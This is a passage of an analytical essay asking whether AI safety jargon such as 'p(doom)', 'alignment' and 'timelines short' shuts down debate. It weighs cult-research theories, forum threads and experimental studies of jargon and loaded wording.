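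Hassan's BITE model lists loaded words and clichés that stop critical thinking as methods of thought control. Hassan tested the model for his doctorate with an online survey of about a thousand people, and reported that the answers formed a single factor, which he named authoritarian control. People who said that a group controlled its members' sleep or money also tended to say that it controlled their thoughts. He took this as evidence that the model measures one real thing. He may be right, but people who hate a group will also tend to say yes to everything on a list of bad practices. And if all the items rise and fall together, the survey can't isolate any effect of language.

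Nobody seems to have published a study giving either questionnaire to rationalists or AI safety researchers. The closest thing is Taylor's remark that in 2017, even before her psychosis, she had most of the symptoms on a list of cult after-effects. Such lists typically include anxiety, guilt and trouble making decisions, which people also have after a divorce or a bad job.

### The dispute over thought reform

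The questionnaires are rooted in an older argument about whether "thought reform" explains anything outside a prison. In the 1980s the American Psychological Association asked a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control, known as DIMPAC, to study the question. Its chair, Margaret Singer, was a psychologist who had examined prisoners returning from Korea and often testified against cults in court. The task force concluded that some groups used such methods and did serious harm.

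In May 1987 the association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology refused to accept the report, saying it lacked "scientific rigor" and an even-handed approach, and warned the task force members not to imply that the association supported it. In the same short memorandum, the board said it did not have enough information to take a position of its own. People who call thought reform a discredited theory often quote the criticism of the report, while people who defend the theory quote the board's statement that it lacked information. Taken together, the two statements leave the theory unproven.

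The sociologist Eileen Barker had by then collected some of the best evidence on the sceptical side. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she followed about a thousand people who attended residential workshops of the Unification Church near London. Around nine in ten did not join, and most who joined had left within a couple of years. Newspapers said the workshops brainwashed people, but if the techniques could overpower the will, they rarely did. Barker thought that most of the people who joined had found something there that suited them.

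Dick Anthony, a psychologist who testified for religious movements, argued that Singer and others had invoked Lifton's work to support a much cruder theory, that a group can take over a person's mind without using force. Lifton had interviewed people whom the Communists could imprison, and few of the Westerners among them emerged as convinced Communists. In 1990 a federal judge in California refused to let Singer testify about thought reform in a fraud case, partly because scientists did not generally accept her theory as applied to religious groups.

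Defenders answer that Barker measured the wrong thing. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki accepted that most people walk away from recruiters, but he thought that brainwashing, where it happens, works on existing members by making it increasingly painful to leave. Low recruitment rates and high departure rates among newcomers are therefore no evidence against it. The right test would compare committed members who want to leave but find they can't with members of other groups who want to leave and do. Critics reply that the feeling of being unable to leave is hard to observe except in the accounts of people who eventually left.

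On Zablocki's version, a vocabulary would matter if it made leaving harder. This could have happened at Leverage. Brennan reports that some researchers depended on the organization for housing, meals, therapy, friends and the handling of their post. A researcher who had also come to describe her own mind in terms of charts and belief reports would have had to explain herself to outsiders in a language she had partly stopped using. An engineer who moves from an alignment team to a bank loses some colleagues and has to explain terms like p(doom) to the new ones, which takes about a minute.

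## Whether the written record shows debate being cut off

Taylor and Soares remember the same conversation differently, and nobody can go back and check what was said. Forum arguments are easier to check because the objection, the reply and whatever followed are still there. People have argued about AI on LessWrong since the late 2000s, so if the field's terms regularly end discussions, the forum should contain many examples. No published study seems to have looked for them. The closest work counts thought-terminating clichés in arguments about vaccines.

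### Counting clichés in vaccine arguments

In *Loaded Language and Conspiracy Theorizing* (2022), Klein and Hendler compared the use of clichés in posts by two groups of parents. They took 26,321 posts from the vaccination board of mothering.com, which has a long anti-vaccine history, and 952 posts mentioning vaccines or shots from Reddit's general parenting forum, where most parents accept vaccination. They searched both sets for clichés collected from books, articles and blog posts, giving priority to phrases that appeared more than once. The clichés included "it is what it is", "so it goes", "agree to disagree" and "do your own research".

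The search found 218 hits on the anti-vaccine board, a rate of 0.83 per cent, and 2 on the parenting forum, a rate of 0.21 per cent. The reported p-value is .04, which means that if both groups really used the phrases equally often, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in a hundred.

The fourfold difference depends on a handful of posts. The parenting sample contained 2 hits. At the anti-vaccine board's rate, it would have contained 954 × 0.0083, or about 8. A standard chi-squared test on these counts gives the reported p-value of .04. If one more parent had written "it is what it is", the p-value would have been about .08, which is not significant by the usual convention.

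The paper describes datasets of 26,321 and 952 posts, but its table of results adds up to 26,362 and 954. In the smaller set, it looks as if somebody counted all 952 posts as free of clichés and then added the 2 that contained them. These discrepancies are too small to affect the percentages, but they are a little worrying in a study whose conclusion depends on two posts.

Klein and Hendler acknowledge that the second sample is small. Comparing these two forums is also a problem, because a board devoted to vaccination attracts arguments about it, and people say "agree to disagree" when they argue. A forum with more quarrels or longer posts would have more hits even if its members thought just as carefully.

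A search hit also doesn't show that anyone stopped thinking. The researchers checked the context of harsh words such as "crucify", to exclude posts about the crucifixion of Jesus, but for clichés they relied on the search alone. In one hit, a parent tells other parents to "always trust your instinct and do your own research", and the second half of that advice is to inquire. A better example of a cliché used in place of reasoning is the parent who felt passionately about not vaccinating, did not know why, and added "It is what it is". Even there, the count doesn't include other people's replies.

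People also use such phrases just to leave a conversation. LessWrong members made this point in *Personal examples of semantic stopsigns*, a thread where they listed their own. A father who says "let's agree to disagree" at dinner may still wonder that night whether he was wrong.

Counting search results would work even less well for technical terms. "It is what it is" has no subject of its own, so people use it in much the same way in any discussion. People who use "p(doom)" may be asking for an estimate, working one out, mocking the exercise or refusing to give a number, so a count would mostly measure how often people talk about AI risk.

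The vaccine study also counted harsh substitutes for "die", such as "kill" and "murder", and found 207 on the anti-vaccine board and 2 on the parenting forum. This is evidence of emotive loading. "Vaccines are killing children" is alarming and false, but unlike "so it goes", it makes a claim that a doctor can answer with figures.

Klein, Hendler and Golbeck (2023) repeated the comparison in *Loaded Language and Conspiracy Theories on Reddit and Parler*, this time between Reddit's conspiracy forum and its forums for science and for amateur stock traders. They report the same result, but they published it as an abstract with no counts. The traders' forum, r/wallstreetbets, was a good choice because its members use a lot of slang. If the conspiracy forum still scored higher, the researchers were probably measuring something other than slang.

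Klein (2023) calls loaded language "a linguistic marker of conspiracy theorizing" in *Loaded language and conspiracy theorizing*, the thesis that brings these studies together. A marker can help a moderator find posts even if it doesn't cause anything. People whose beliefs are constantly under attack may use clichés because they are tired of defending themselves.

### The campaign against "p(doom)"

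On LessWrong, people who worry about AI regularly criticize their own terms. *Stop talking about p(doom)* asks them to give up the expression, mainly because nobody knows what it refers to. It might mean the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, the chance that it does so within two hundred, or the chance that everyone dies shortly after somebody builds a superintelligence, assuming somebody does.

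Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that anyone builds a superintelligence this century, and a 50 per cent chance that it would kill everyone if they did. By her estimates, the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone this century is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. She can honestly give her p(doom) as 20 per cent, or as 50 per cent if she assumes that superintelligence is built, and a listener who hears both figures may think she has changed her mind.

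A commenter described a worse case. Alice and Bob both think AI will very probably take power away from humanity, and neither is very afraid that it will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of power as doom and puts the probability of doom at 90 per cent. Bob counts only AI killing everyone, puts the probability at 5 per cent, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge. They agree about what is likely to happen but never discuss whether it would be acceptable, which is where they disagree.

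Other readers added to the confusion, or at least exposed it. One asked whether the number should include nuclear war and engineered plagues. Another made up three probabilities (5 per cent that AI causes a disaster, 15 per cent that it prevents one, and 50 per cent that humans ruin everything with or without it) and asked what single number they came to. The reply was that nobody should give a single number.

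Exchanging p(doom) estimates can close a question in a way Lifton did not describe. No authority imposes the term, and nobody forbids people to restate their estimate in a longer sentence. But a number sounds precise, so two people who have exchanged estimates may think they have finished comparing their views when they have hardly begun.

*Stop talking about p(doom)* also calls the term a "shibboleth", a word that marks the speaker as a member of the group. According to the post, people who worry about AI celebrate when a politician uses it, and some quote a high figure to show that they belong. The post cites a half-remembered Twitter joke that anyone whose p(doom) is too low can lose access to the effective altruists' "cuddle pile". The joke is weak evidence, but pressure to give a high number would be more serious than the use of a fashionable term. One commenter thought the term hardly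 mattered, since believing that AI might kill everyone sets a person apart far more than any abbreviation.

The post criticises the word but not the belief. It is written for people who already want to reduce the risk, and it says that many people who call p(doom) a made-up number show "motivated innumeracy", meaning that they lose their grasp of probability when it suits them. Some surely do, but a person can understand probability well and still doubt that anyone has grounds for a figure of 20 per cent.

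For general audiences, the post recommends sentences like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." This is easier to understand than p(doom), but more emotive, and harder to dispute because it contains no estimate. A commenter objected that listeners would answer that every technology is risky, and that the speaker would then need probabilities after all. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to persuade people, which a group can debate for years without anyone in it doubting that AI is dangerous.

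### From "safety" to "notkilleveryoneism"

The field's own name has also caused trouble. *Alignment and safety part one*, a researcher's history of the terms, quotes the observation in the researcher's 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" had recently become more popular than "AI safety". It also quotes a colleague who had recently said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The researcher remarks that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

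People disagree about whether anyone planned the change. Landau Taylor called it a rebranding in an essay on the movement's strategy, and a reader on LessWrong marked this claim "Seems wrong". Another member remembered that "alignment" had meant preventing an existential catastrophe from the start. On that account, the word was perhaps a poor choice, but nobody had changed words to look better.

Yudkowsky then promoted the term "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is hard to confuse with making chatbots polite. In March 2023, MIRI (2023) published a post about an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The new name includes a prediction, since someone who says they work on stopping AI from killing everyone seems to accept that it might. One member warned others to be careful with the term unless they were confident that misaligned AI would kill literally everyone.

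*Response to nostalgebraist* defends "notkilleveryoneism" against another insider's criticism and says it is fine that the pitch has nothing to do with longtermism. The post also says that its writer sometimes self-describes as a "doomer". It grants that this may be bad reasoning and bad publicity, but adds that it "sounds cool".

The movement's repeated name changes cause problems for outsiders. One critic complained that it had no name its members endorsed, because the new name had not caught on and the old ones had fallen out of favour. Whatever name a critic uses, someone can object to it before addressing the criticism.

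Some of the disputes over terms are also about which harms deserve attention. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* points out that AI too weak to destroy the world is safe in one sense, and that engineers know how to make it. They have not yet made a system that is both safe and powerful enough to matter. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the simple idea that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI is AI safety research, and find that this conflicts with how the field's researchers and organisations talk. People who study discrimination by AI systems object that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased software is no danger to the people it harms.

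*Don't call it AI alignment*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains the kind of objection that Borretti thinks the word prevents. A contributor pointed out that human values "gave us war, slavery" and farms where billions of animals suffer, so an AI aligned with those values might not be a good thing. Elsewhere in the thread, somebody defending the word wrote that there had been "tons of discussion about this", that most of the field disagreed, and that the other side was missing some complications. The same person then used definitions from a paper to explain why "alignment" and "control" are different things. Without that explanation, the reply would have been a good example of closing a question by authority.

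### Stopsigns and the Taboo game

Rationalists call what Lifton described a "semantic stopsign". Yudkowsky (2007), in *Semantic Stopsigns*, uses the term for words that act as a traffic signal meaning "do not think past this point". He took the idea from Jonathan Wallace, who had applied it to people who answer "God!" when asked what caused the universe. Klein and Hendler give "semantic stop-signs" as another name for thought-terminating clichés. Rationalists were writing about this fault nearly twenty years before Borretti accused AI safety people of it.

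One of Yudkowsky's examples closely resembles Borretti's, with the terms reversed. Yudkowsky knew a man who answered every hard question about governing AI, nanotechnology or genetic engineering with "Liberal democracy!" The man thought anyone who asked how well democracies had handled problems this tricky was a bad person. Borretti asks what will happen to democracy, and people tell him about alignment. Several commenters defended Yudkowsky's acquaintance because they thought "liberal democracy" was a pretty good answer, since nothing else had a better record.

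For Yudkowsky, a word is a stopsign when the person using it fails to consider the obvious next question. He says no word is a stopsign in itself, and admits that "intelligence" once had this effect on him. He also warns readers against dismissing whatever they dislike with "Oh, it's just a stopsign!" The same warning applies to people who have just discovered Lifton. Some members think Yudkowsky forgot his own warning when he attacked "emergence" as an empty explanation. They reply that calling life an emergent phenomenon does tell us that it needed no designer.

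A commenter wanted to count only a refusal to think further as a stopsign, because nobody lives long enough to pursue every question and a mere failure to do so proves little. This stricter definition would bring the stopsign closer to Lifton's cliché, because a group can punish people who refuse to stop asking. Yudkowsky defines the stopsign as a fault in one person's thinking, so a member could regularly check herself for stopsigns and never notice that she goes quiet whenever Yudkowsky has spoken.

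*Semantic stopsign*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, recommends Rationalist Taboo as a remedy. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Taboo Your Words*, adapted it from a party game where players describe something without using the obvious words. In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. Once they give up the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes vibrations in the air and Barry says that nobody has the experience of hearing it, so they no longer disagree.

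The game can also expose a disagreement. Yudkowsky imagines a group of futurists who agree that artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years. If they couldn't use the words "artificial intelligence", "computers" or "think", they would have to say what they expect to see, and he guesses that they would then disagree. He advises against simply defining a troublesome term, since the definition may only replace it with another one.

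A set of guidelines for rationalist discussion applies this to the community's own slang. In its example, someone says that psychedelic therapy isn't "a very EA research area", where EA stands for effective altruism. Without the abbreviation, the speaker might mean that it isn't one of the twenty most cost-effective ways to improve the future, or that respectable people associate psychedelics with recreational drugs. Medical trials could answer the objection about cost-effectiveness but would do little to change the reputation of psychedelics.

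Members have applied the rule to their own most important words. In posts that link back to *Taboo Your Words*, they asked people to taboo "rationality" in 2009 and to work harder at tabooing "Friendly AI", an earlier name for roughly what people now call aligned AI, in 2012. *Rationalist Taboo*, another wiki entry, compares the practice to what philosophers call "unpacking" a term, though it is less common for a movement to ask its members to do without its own name for itself.

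Taboo, a rule for opening up discussions, can also shut one down. One member complained that people use it to clarify their opponents' thoughts and seldom their own. For example, nobody can explain the colour red to a person who has never seen it. A player who concludes from this that the experience of red is an illusion has used the rule to stop thinking about it.

In a LessWrong discussion about why some rationalist groups had turned out so badly, one member claimed that an organisation which lasts for generations can't really be that weird. Another asked for the same claim without the word "weird", a request known on the site as tabooing a word. The first member refused, and a long quarrel followed about what such a request obliges anyone to do. A moderator then said that these requests were standard on LessWrong, told the first member to answer or drop the subject, and locked the thread.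 The request was fair and the quarrel was unproductive, but enforcing the rule about restating one's terms also ended a conversation about whether the community's power structures were unhealthy.

### Links in place of answers

People on LessWrong often reply to an objection with a link to an old post. This saves time because newcomers tend to raise the same few points, and a post from 2008 may already answer them well. But it can also leave the newcomer with several thousand words to read without knowing which parts are relevant.

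The comments on *Stop talking about p(doom)* contain both kinds of link. One sceptic argued that p(doom) is at best a rough guess, so the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and any estimate therefore covers everything from 0 to 100 per cent. The reply was that the factor of ten should apply to the odds, not the percentage. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. Dividing those odds by ten gives 1 to 90, or about 1 per cent, and multiplying them by ten gives 10 to 9, or about 53 per cent. That range is wide, but much narrower than 0 to 100 per cent. The reply linked to one of the forum's old posts on probability, but a reader could follow the argument without it.

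Another commenter called p(doom) a useless metric made of guesses and asked for measurable criteria. Someone replied, "I don't think you understand how probability works", and linked to an essay. The essay may be good, but the reply doesn't say what the commenter got wrong, and it changes the subject from the estimate to the commenter's competence. The reader who linked to "logical rudeness" in defence of Yudkowsky's book did much the same.

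On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of rationalist jargon complained of "link homework", which is having to follow a link to understand a term. The critic liked "typical mind fallacy", the mistake of assuming that other people's minds are like your own, because a newcomer can guess what it means. But "inferential gap", the distance between what a speaker takes for granted and what the listener knows, seemed to the critic to need a link when a plain sentence would have been enough. A defender answered that the guidelines already tell people to use jargon only if they are willing to explain it on request. That rule is reasonable, but a newcomer who doesn't want to look ignorant may never ask.

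The most damaging example involves the phrase "timelines short", which no critic seems to have picked out. In the discussion of Landau Taylor's essay, a contributor described talking to more than five people connected with funders about research on making humans more intelligent, and reported that every one of them said something like "eh, doesn't matter, timelines short". "Timelines" are forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive, so the reply means that AI will arrive before more intelligent humans could help.

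"Timelines short" is easy to restate, and anyone can deny it by giving a later date. In the contributor's account, though, it cuts off inquiry, because funders use it to dismiss any project that would take twenty years, whatever its merits. The only evidence for this is the contributor's memory, and the contributor presumably wanted the funders to be more enthusiastic. The funders may also have been right about the dates.

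The same contributor thought that many people with short timelines repeat sentences they did not work out for themselves. Somebody objected that people do check the arguments before accepting them. The contributor replied that they clearly haven't, because they can't hold an interesting conversation about the subject and have no examples that stand up to questioning and no open questions of their own. This is a harsh judgment of people the contributor disagrees with, but it offers a better test than a word count, because a person who has stopped thinking at a phrase will have nothing to say when asked about it.

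Landau Taylor's essay had a mixed reception. The member who posted it on LessWrong called it the best sociological account of the field's last decade that he had seen, and urged people to engage with it. Some did so at length. Others replied "Bad faith" to particular passages, and one could not bring himself to read it properly because he thought the author had "an ax to grind". A critical essay would probably get a similar reception on any forum whose members care about the subject.

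### A field that cites itself

A community can argue often about words and still seldom hear from outsiders. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the field produces what it counts as knowledge, focusing on four activities: building an online community through forums and careers advice, forecasting AI, writing research papers, and running prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and hold together several groups with overlapping interests, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk.

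A term might gain authority without anyone telling people to stop asking questions about it. Suppose a student reads about "alignment" on a forum, gets advice from a careers service to work on it, and enters a competition whose judges already use the word. By the time she writes a paper, she may have met nobody who would ask her what it means, and had little occasion to ask that herself.

Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, claimed in its announcement of a talk by Ahmed on this research that the field's culture "fuses" its members' "moral convictions and knowledge claims". That resembles Lifton's sacred science, but cancer researchers also combine a conviction that cancer should be cured with claims about how it spreads. The resemblance is worrying only if the conviction protects the claims from criticism, and showing this would require cases in which people in the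 field ignored good criticism.

Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe AI safety in detail and deliberately did not study parallel communities. Their study can therefore show that the field's activities support one another, but not that the field is more closed than climate science or development economics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a more modest criticism. It describes researchers who built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. Referees from other departments may be slow and know little about the field, but they will at least question what they don't understand.

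### A study that could test the charge

Researchers could test the charge by sampling exchanges instead of words. Each exchange would begin with an objection on LessWrong or a similar forum, such as a comment asking who would control an aligned superintelligence. The researchers would choose the objections before looking at the replies, then sort the replies into two groups. The first group would link to an old post or use a term from a preset list, such as "alignment", "infohazard" or "short timelines". The second would answer in ordinary words.

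Coders would then read what came after the reply and record whether anyone asked the obvious follow-up question or answered the objection on its merits, and whether the person who raised the objection returned to the discussion. They should not see the reply itself, because a coder who dislikes its jargon may be too quick to judge that it cut off debate. Several coders should judge each exchange. Klein and Hendler had three people rate how mild or harsh various words were, and their agreement was at least 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Coders would probably agree less often about whether a comment deals with an objection.

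The researchers would also need a forum on another subject, with long posts, threaded replies and voting, and a list of that forum's own terms. Let L be the share of objections on LessWrong that get a proper follow-up, and M the share on the matched forum. The quantity to measure is

(L after plain words − L after a term) − (M after plain words − M after a term)

Suppose the share on LessWrong falls from 50 per cent after plain words to 40 per cent after a term, while on the other forum it falls from 50 to 45. Half of the ten-point fall on LessWrong would then be the effect that jargon has on any forum. If the two falls were equal, the charge that AI safety is special would fail, though its terms might still do some harm.

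To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point fall on LessWrong, researchers would need about 390 exchanges in each group. To detect a ten-point difference between the two falls, they would need about 780 in each of the four groups, or some 3,100 altogether, and more if the same few people wrote many of the replies. One university department could read that many.

Silence after a reply would be the hardest response to interpret. People are most likely to reply with a term or a link when an objection is old and has a good answer, and someone who gets a good answer may have nothing to add. The coders would therefore have to judge separately whether the reply, or the page it links to, answered the objection. They could also check whether the same person raised the point again elsewhere, which would probably mean the reply had not satisfied them.

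It would help to follow LessWrong members onto sites where few readers belong to the movement. In *Among Us*, Corso, Russo and colleagues tracked people across forums, using more than 500 million Reddit comments written over ten years. They found that people active in conspiracy forums write in a distinctive way even in forums about news or hobbies. On Lifton's account, a loaded phrase gets its force from the group, so "alignment" should end fewer arguments among outsiders. If it ended just as many, boredom or confusion would be a more likely explanation than totalism.

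Even a good study of this kind would miss people who read a forum but never posted because they felt stupid. It would also miss conversations inside AI companies, where a junior employee who keeps asking questions risks more than downvotes. The companies keep records of their internal chat and could let outside researchers code them in the same way.

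## What experiments show about jargon and loaded wording

Experimenters can test the effect of wording by giving similar people the same information in different words. If they assign the versions at random, a large enough difference between the groups probably comes from the wording. A forum thread is weaker evidence, because an argument that stopped soon after somebody used a technical term might have stopped anyway. Much of the experimental work is about science and medicine. Two large studies about AI vary a message's subject as well as its wording, so we learn less from them about vocabulary.

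### Jargon that puts readers off

For *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues had 650 American adults read short paragraphs online about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph. In an example from Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020), they read that the surgical robot works because of "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the others read that programming makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky.

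The readers rated how easy the text was on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without it, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a change of wording. Half of the readers could see definitions by moving the mouse over an underlined term. This made no measurable difference to how easy they found the text, even though the definitions used the same words as the plain version. Some readers may never have moved the mouse, but others must have read the definitions, because having them available changed support for the technologies by 0.22 of a point.

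Bullock and colleagues also concluded that jargon makes people resist a message and see more risk in a new technology. Their evidence for this is weaker, because it depends on a chain of three links. Readers of the plain version scored 0.73 of a point higher on ease. Each extra point of ease went with 0.30 of a point less resistance, meaning that readers argued back less and felt less pressured. Each point of resistance went with 0.51 of a point more perceived risk. The effect along the whole chain is the product:

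0.73 × (−0.30) × 0.51 ≈ −0.11

If the chain is real, plain wording lowered perceived risk by about a tenth of a point. But Bullock and colleagues randomized only which version people read, not how much they resisted it. Someone who already feared surgical robots might have argued with the text however it was worded. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that the later links may not be causal.

*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, published by Hillary Shulman and colleagues in 2020, uses data from the same 650 people, so the two papers should count as one experiment. Those who had read the jargon said they were less interested in science and felt less informed about it and less qualified to discuss it. Definitions did not help here either. Shulman thinks difficult words signal to people "that they don't belong".

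Earlier studies suggested that plain language makes readers overestimate how much they have understood and makes the writer seem less expert. A survey of 1,192 people, *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, did not reproduce these effects.

A newcomer who meets "inferential gap" or "p(doom)" on a forum may react as Shulman's readers did and decide that the discussion is for other people. The regulars could still argue with one another, and according to Physics Today's *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests*, jargon can help convey ideas precisely among professionals. But the regulars lose the objections the newcomer would have raised, and they may never find out, because the newcomer left without commenting.

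### Jargon that hides a gap

Jargon can also make a bad explanation look better. In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of well-known findings in psychology. One was the "curse of knowledge," in which people who know that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding.

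Some participants read a version of the explanation that began by mentioning brain scans and the circuitry of the frontal lobe. This added nothing because, as *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* points out, it mostly restated the finding in neuroscience terms. On a scale from −3 to 3, 81 people without training in the subject rated the bad explanations −0.73 on average without the neuroscience and 0.16 with it. Their ratings of the good explanations hardly changed. A group of 22 students taking a neuroscience class also rated the bad explanations higher when they mentioned the brain, but 48 experts did not. The experts rated the good explanations lower when the irrelevant neuroscience was added.

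Later work supports part of this. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. The paper's own online study had 430 participants, whose education ranged from no high school diploma to a professorship in neuroscience. As before, neuroscience language raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. But it did not clearly raise ratings more for bad explanations than for good ones, so it may make explanations more appealing in general rather than specifically hide the flaws in bad ones.

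Väth and colleagues had also repeated one item with 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen, who preferred the good explanation without neuroscience. Yet in the online study, people rated good explanations only 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20. Many readers, including some experts, were satisfied with a sentence that explained nothing, whether or not it contained jargon.

The evidence is weaker for a related claim, that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing. According to *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, two reviews and several other studies failed to replicate the effect.

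*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) comes closer to Lifton's worry. It reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. One included explanations of why some sweets give off light when crushed. A circular version said that crushing the sweets can result in visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. Across the experiment's three topics, adding jargon raised satisfaction by 0.68 of a point, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. When jargon replaced ordinary words, people were still more satisfied than with the plain version, although they found the text harder to understand.

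Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume the unfamiliar words fill it. Two results support this. Jargon did not make complete explanations more satisfying, and made them less satisfying when it replaced plain words. Invented terms also made circular explanations more satisfying, even though readers couldn't have learned any chemistry from a meaningless word like "dryholysis", which replaced "hydrolysis" in an explanation about food waste.

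The effect shrank when people had to use what they had read. In one experiment, they answered a follow-up question that only a complete explanation would have prepared them for. In another, they wrote their own explanation, and the advantage of the jargon version then fell by about half. Cruz and Lombrozo found that 78 per cent of the people who read the jargon and then wrote good explanations left the jargon out. These results are decent experimental support for the rationalists' game of Taboo.

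It also supports Nguyen's suspicion that people mistake a feeling of clarity for understanding. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that jargon may lead people to stop looking for information too early, but they measured ratings, not how many questions people went on to ask. A person can be satisfied with an explanation and still ask about it. The readers' assumption was also reasonable, since someone who reads "base excision repair" in an article about cancer can expect that a biologist could explain the rest. A newcomer who assumes the same about "alignment" will be wrong if the experts are still arguing about what it means.

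### Loaded words in a patient's chart

Loaded words, unlike jargon such as "charged leptons", are usually easy to understand. Goddu and colleagues (2018) gave each of 413 medical students and residents one of two notes about the same hypothetical man in severe pain from sickle cell disease. The neutral note said that he usually needed opioids for such attacks and had spent an afternoon with friends. The other called him "narcotic dependent" and said that he had been hanging out with friends outside McDonald's.

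On a scale of positive attitudes towards the patient from 7 to 35, readers of the loaded note averaged 20.6 and readers of the neutral note averaged 25.6. The residents also chose how to treat his pain. On a scale from 2 to 7, where higher numbers meant stronger treatment, they averaged 5.56 after the loaded note and 6.22 after the neutral one. *Words Matter*, a workshop for health professionals on stigmatizing language, cites this result and a similar one from mental health care, where professionals who read about a "substance abuser" were more judgmental of the patient's character and more willing to recommend punishment than those who read a milder description.

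These readers had medical training and a duty to the patient, and no group was pressing them to agree. "Doomer" and "cult" may well have a similar effect on an editor deciding whether to print an article. But the doctors did not necessarily stop thinking. A resident who reads "narcotic dependent" may infer that a colleague has met this man before and doubts that he is in pain. The resident could ask what that claim about the patient is based on. The problem is that the colleague never had to state the claim or give a reason for it.

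### Which warnings about AI persuade strangers

Campaigners also test wording, but to learn what will move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted more public pressure for AI regulation and doubted that talk of extinction would produce it. They showed 1,063 Americans a set of 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

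Messages about jobs did best on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Wording also mattered within a theme. One message about mental health, in which a speaker says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the average for its theme. People chose the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst.

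If the language of doom overpowered people's judgment, these messages should have done better among strangers. But the test did not compare "doom" with a calmer word for the same danger, and it measured only which message people found compelling. Someone might rank extinction last because it seems unlikely, remote, or unpleasant to think about.

Trippenbach and colleagues favour psychological explanations. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to connect with dangers nobody has experienced. A footnote adds that "much of the population may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message. This does badly on the question about denial, because it treats rejecting the message as a symptom. The same paper cites polls in which both experts and the public consider catastrophe unlikely. A person who thinks so has an ordinary disagreement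 with the campaigners, which the campaigners could answer with evidence about AI.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics also say that talk of existential risk takes attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, the vocabulary could keep people from discussing a set of questions, even if it doesn't end any single argument.

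Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals in three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

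Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. The later experiments also asked how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter if they happened. Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 of a point on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines therefore had some effect, which makes it more informative that they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms:

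| What people rated about present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Each number compares people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of those would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance, so the p-values need correcting for the number of tests. After that correction, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant.

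The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction, and its corrected p-value of .051 only just misses the threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment found no such drop. Its margin of error is about 0.3 either way, so a fall of much more than 0.2 of a point among its participants is unlikely. But the two results differ by more than would usually happen by chance, and the experiments were not identical. Half the participants in the second were British, and everyone in it rated only one statement of each kind, while participants in the third rated them all and could compare them. Talk of extinction might make present harms seem smaller to some people in some settings, and the paper's title is a little stronger than its results justify.

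Whatever they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", which is a fair summary.

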